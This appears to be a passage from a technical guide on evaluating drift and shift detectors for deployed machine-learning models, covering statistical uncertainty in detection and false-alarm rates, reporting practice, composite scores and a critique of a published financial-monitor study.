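A team that only wants to decide how to keep a model up to date should measure the accuracy of the updated model. It doesn't matter whether each retraining followed a real shift, as long as the predictions improve enough to justify doing it. The comparison should include fixed schedules, especially one that retrains as often as the detector does. If a detector triggers 20 retrainings, they should yield higher accuracy than 20 evenly spaced ones, because otherwise the timing of its alarms hasn't helped.

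In the study by Gower-Winter and colleagues, the choice of classifier usually mattered more than the choice of detector, so an evaluator should also try other models. A random forest with no shift detection, periodically retrained on all the data so far, was among the best methods overall. For example, it reached 79.0 percent on the Yoga data, while neither naive Bayes nor a Hoeffding tree exceeded 57 percent with any detector.

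Gower-Winter and colleagues go further and call drift detection "ill-posed", because usually nobody can verify when a real stream changed. This is a strong objection to claims about detection on unannotated data, but it doesn't apply to injected shifts, whose onsets are known. A well-chosen retraining schedule also doesn't replace an alarm when someone has to act on the change.

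## Reporting a result and judging someone else's

Cerqueira and colleagues ran each detector 50 times for every dataset and kind of shift. If a detector finds 40 of 50 shifts, its detection rate is 80 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval of about 67 to 89 percent. A second detector that finds 44 has a rate of 88 percent, which is inside that interval. With only 50 shifts each, a difference of eight points could easily be luck.

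### How many shifts and how long a stream

To estimate a detection rate p to within a margin E, an evaluator needs about

number of shifts = 3.84 × p(1 − p) / E²

An evaluator who expects a detection rate of 80 percent needs 61 shifts for a margin of error of ten percentage points, 246 for five points and 683 for three. Reporting abrupt and gradual shifts separately requires that many of each. To have an 80 percent chance of distinguishing detectors with true rates of 80 and 90 percent, the evaluator needs about 200 shifts for each detector. Fewer are usually enough if both detectors run on the same streams, because the easy and hard shifts are then the same for both.

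A short test without false alarms is only weak evidence that they are rare. A detector that raises a false alarm every ten days on average has about a 4 percent chance of raising none in 30 independent days without a shift, so 30 days without an alarm barely rules that rate out. In general, no alarms in n days gives an upper limit of about 3/n alarms per day. To show that false alarms come at most once a month, the bank needs 90 days without any. But a detector that averages one every 90 days would pass that test only 37 percent of the time, so a longer test is wise. The bank can allow one false alarm in a 142-day test, or two in a 189-day test.

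Measuring the false alarm rate takes much more data than setting a limit on it. Estimating it to within 20 percent requires about 100 false alarms, or about eight years of records if they occur once a month.

*What Changed?* usefully reports an upper limit alongside its clean result. Its own monitor raised no false alarms in 40 runs, but the true rate could be as high as 9 percent of runs (by a slightly stricter formula than 3/n). The monitor also missed no shifts, but only 30 of the runs contained one, so the same formula gives a limit of 12 percent for misses. For the SEA stream alone, which had ten runs, the limit is 31 percent.

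### Alarms from the same stream

All these calculations assume independent results, but alarms within one stream are seldom independent. False alarms cluster when a detector keeps testing overlapping data. Shifts in the same stream also share a base learner, so if the learner recovers badly from one shift, its errors are already high when the next one begins, which makes that shift harder to detect.

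A rough correction divides the number of shifts by 1 + (m − 1)r, where m is the number of shifts per stream and r is the correlation between results in the same stream. If the 50 shifts came from five streams of ten and r is 0.3, they count as only about 13.5 independent shifts, and the interval for 80 percent widens to between 53 and 93 percent. Many short streams are therefore better than a few long ones for measuring detection. For false alarms, the evaluator can count the streams with at least one alarm.

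The same caution applies to datasets. Cerqueira and colleagues have 350 runs for each kind of shift, enough to describe detector performance on their seven datasets quite precisely. But the effective sample size is closer to seven for predicting how a detector will do on a new dataset.

### What to report together

A reader needs the following to interpret a result:

- the parts that count as the system, and the changes that count as shifts
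- the detection rate, the delay and reaction time, and the false alarm rate with its denominator, all at the same threshold and with intervals
- the same figures for each kind and size of shift
- the detection window and the rule for matching alarms to shifts, including repeated alarms
- the threshold, and the data used to set it
- the label delay
- task performance before the shift, after it, and after the system's response

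The size of the shifts matters because larger ones aren't always easier to detect. Minato and colleagues found that a CUSUM can miss most of the largest shifts because their adaptive forest recovers so quickly. With a threshold of 25, the CUSUM also missed every shift that raised the error rate by less than 11 percentage points. An average over all sizes would mostly reflect how many shifts of each size the evaluator included.

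Mean and median delays can also give different impressions. In the same study, after a 33-point shift, the forest began replacing its trees at least 8 times as fast as a single adaptive tree by mean delay, but only 3.1 times as fast by median delay. Some very slow runs had raised the single tree's mean.

A threshold that works on one set of data may not work on new data, even from the same generator. *What Changed?* set its thresholds on one group of unchanged streams and measured false alarms on other unchanged streams. It also rebuilt WATCH, a monitor other researchers published in 2025, and chose a setting that gave no false alarms on the first group. WATCH then raised alarms on two of five new unchanged streams. Five streams are too few to estimate the false alarm rate precisely (the interval is 12 to 77 percent), but they are enough to show that the setting doesn't rule out false alarms.

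The paper also measured the effect of late labels. Its monitor took 1,300 items to detect a change in the correct answers when labels came immediately, 2,300 when they came 1,000 items late, and 3,300 when they came 2,000 items late. If a report states its label delay, readers can similarly adjust the detection time for their own delay.

Task performance shows how useful an alarm was. On STAGGER, an artificial stream whose labelling rule changes, retraining after alarms raised accuracy from 60.4 to 86.2 percent. On a stream where only the inputs changed, retraining used 2,000 labels and raised accuracy from 89.4 to 89.6 percent. The alarms were correct on both streams, but the change in inputs had barely reduced accuracy.

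### Separate figures or a single score

Kriuk requires joint reporting because a system can easily get a high detection rate by raising alarms all the time. He ranks one system as more adaptive than another only if it is at least as good on all five parts of his profile (his four axes and task performance) and better on at least one. Otherwise, the report should list which parts favour which system.

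This rule avoids arbitrary weights, but it will seldom produce a winner, as Kriuk acknowledges. It also treats regime awareness as one part without saying how to combine its three quantities, though an evaluator can apply the rule to the three directly. If two detectors' rankings on these quantities were unrelated, one detector would win on all three in a quarter of comparisons. The real share is probably lower, because a more sensitive threshold shortens the delay but adds false alarms. The rule also needs a margin within which scores count as tied. Otherwise, a meaningless difference of 0.1 points on one quantity could prevent a much better detector from winning.

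Iovine and colleagues argue that practical benchmarking often calls for a single score, since someone choosing among ten detectors on 16 streams can't easily compare hundreds of separate figures. They therefore rank detectors by their M1 score, which multiplies detection rate, the share of alarms that are correct, and speed. They warn that a high score doesn't guarantee good results on all three.

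A composite score also gives each kind of mistake an implicit weight. Suppose a bank expects four shifts a year. Detector A misses 10 percent of shifts and raises 24 false alarms a year, while detector B misses 30 percent and raises one. If their delays are equal, M1 is more than four times as high for B. But if a missed shift costs the bank 100,000 euros, A is cheaper as long as a false alarm costs less than about 3,500 euros. M1 doesn't include these costs, so it is more useful for shortening a long list of detectors than for making the final choice.

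### A published test of two financial monitors

In *AI Governance for Institutional Readiness in Finance*, Aldridge and Krawciw (2026) tested two monitors on simulated data, and their appendix is better than most reports of this kind. In the first simulation, a trading program makes smaller trades when costs are high. From period 300 of 500, it reacts six times as strongly to costs. The monitor measures how closely trade size follows costs over the last 20 periods. A "passive" version uses only the observed trades, while a "replay" version also reruns the program with altered costs, which removes the effect of everything else that influences a trade.

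In the second simulation, a model declines suspicious card purchases. After retraining, it treats customers from one group as riskier, although group membership is unrelated to fraud. The overall share of declined purchases stays at about 12.5 percent, but the share of the group's honest customers who are declined rises from 11 to 25 percent. The monitor checks how far wrong decisions were from the borderline, since a biased model makes more confident mistakes. In the run that the paper describes in detail, it raised an alarm after 13 batches of 1,000 purchases. Neither the overall decline rate nor the losses from fraud set off an alarm in 200 batches.

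The appendix repeats the tests with 30 random seeds for each of 27 settings. It sets each threshold on the data before period 200, counts false alarms in periods 200 to 299, and allows 200 periods for detection. These are some of the results, with thresholds in standard deviations from the normal average:

| Monitor and shift | Threshold | Runs with detection | Mean delay if detected | Share of unchanged periods with a false alarm |
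|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trading (replay), main shift | 4 | 100% | 5.5 periods | 0.97% |
| Fraud, main shift | 3 | 100% | 17.9 batches | 0.43% |
| Fraud, main shift | 4 | 100% | 35.1 batches | 0% |
| Fraud, main shift | 5 | 80% | 82.7 batches | 0% |
| Fraud, weaker shift | 3 | 83% | 65.4 batches | 0.43% |

Measuring false alarms on separate data was worthwhile. If the trading statistic followed a normal distribution with a known average and spread, a threshold of four standard deviations would give false alarms in about 0.003 percent of periods. The measured rate was about 300 times as high. Aldridge and Krawciw also deserve credit for publishing the fraud monitor's poor results on weaker shifts.

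The evidence is still weaker than it first appears. The replay monitor detected the shift in all 810 trading runs, but its false alarm rate was identical for all three strengths of shift, which suggests the same 30 random streams were used for each. For any one setting, 30 detections in 30 runs are compatible with a true detection rate of about 90 percent. The fraud monitor's 83 percent has an interval of 66 to 93 percent.

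In the fraud test, 13 of 3,000 unchanged batches triggered false alarms, but the appendix doesn't show how many of the 30 streams they came from. A 200-batch window would contain at least one false alarm 58 percent of the time if the alarms were independent, but only about 8 percent of the time if they came in runs of ten. Some detections of the weaker shift may therefore be chance alarms, and how many can't be determined from the published figures.

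The delays need adjusting as well. The mean delay of 65.4 batches for the weaker shift leaves out the five runs in which the monitor missed it. Counting each of those runs as 200 batches raises the mean to 88. The fraud monitor also has to wait for customers to dispute charges. If a batch is one day's purchases and disputes take six weeks, the 18-batch delay for the main shift becomes 60 days.

In the single trading run in the main text, the replay version took 7 periods and the passive version 55. Over 30 runs the averages were 5.5 and 16.3, so that run greatly exaggerated the difference. Even the averages aren't a fair comparison, because the appendix gives no false alarm rate for the passive version.

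The authors also justify the fraud monitor's threshold with the same runs they use to score it. Every shift they test is abrupt and starts at period 300. They acknowledge that they didn't test gradual changes, and they advise institutions to repeat the tests on their own data.

### Signs of a misleading score

| Why the score may be too good | Sign in the report | What to ask for |
|---|---|---|
| The detector raises alarms constantly | No false alarm rate, or no long stretch without a shift | The score of a program that raises equally many alarms at random |
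| The detection window is generous | The window is missing, or almost fills the gap between shifts | The results with half the window |
| The shifts are easy | Only abrupt shifts, or only one large size | Results by size, down to the smallest shift that matters |
| The developers tuned the detector on the test streams | "Best settings", or settings with no explanation | A run on new streams with the settings fixed |
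| The mean delay leaves out missed shifts | A short delay beside a low detection rate | A mean or median that treats misses as censored |
| Long events dominate the score | The score counts data points instead of shifts | The share of events with at least one alarm |

*What Changed?* lists a delay of 1,000 items for D3, a detector that uses only inputs. That delay excludes missed shifts, and D3 missed every change in the labelling rule, so the figure comes entirely from streams where the inputs changed. The same table also lists the misses.

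Better accuracy doesn't prove that a system detected a shift either, and Gower-Winter and colleagues call that inference a logical fallacy.

Puccetti and Ceccarelli found a case of long events dominating a score when they tested the classifier XGBoost on recorded attacks against a public transport computer system. Its F1 score was 0.95 when they counted individual data points, yet it detected only half of the attacks. Some flooding attacks contained about 400,000 data points each, and XGBoost recognised nearly all of those points, so its score was high even though it missed many shorter attacks.

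They also compared average delays at different false positive rates. Allowing more false positives usually shortened the average delay, but sometimes lengthened it because the detector caught additional attacks late. In those cases, the average alone would have made the more sensitive setting look slower.
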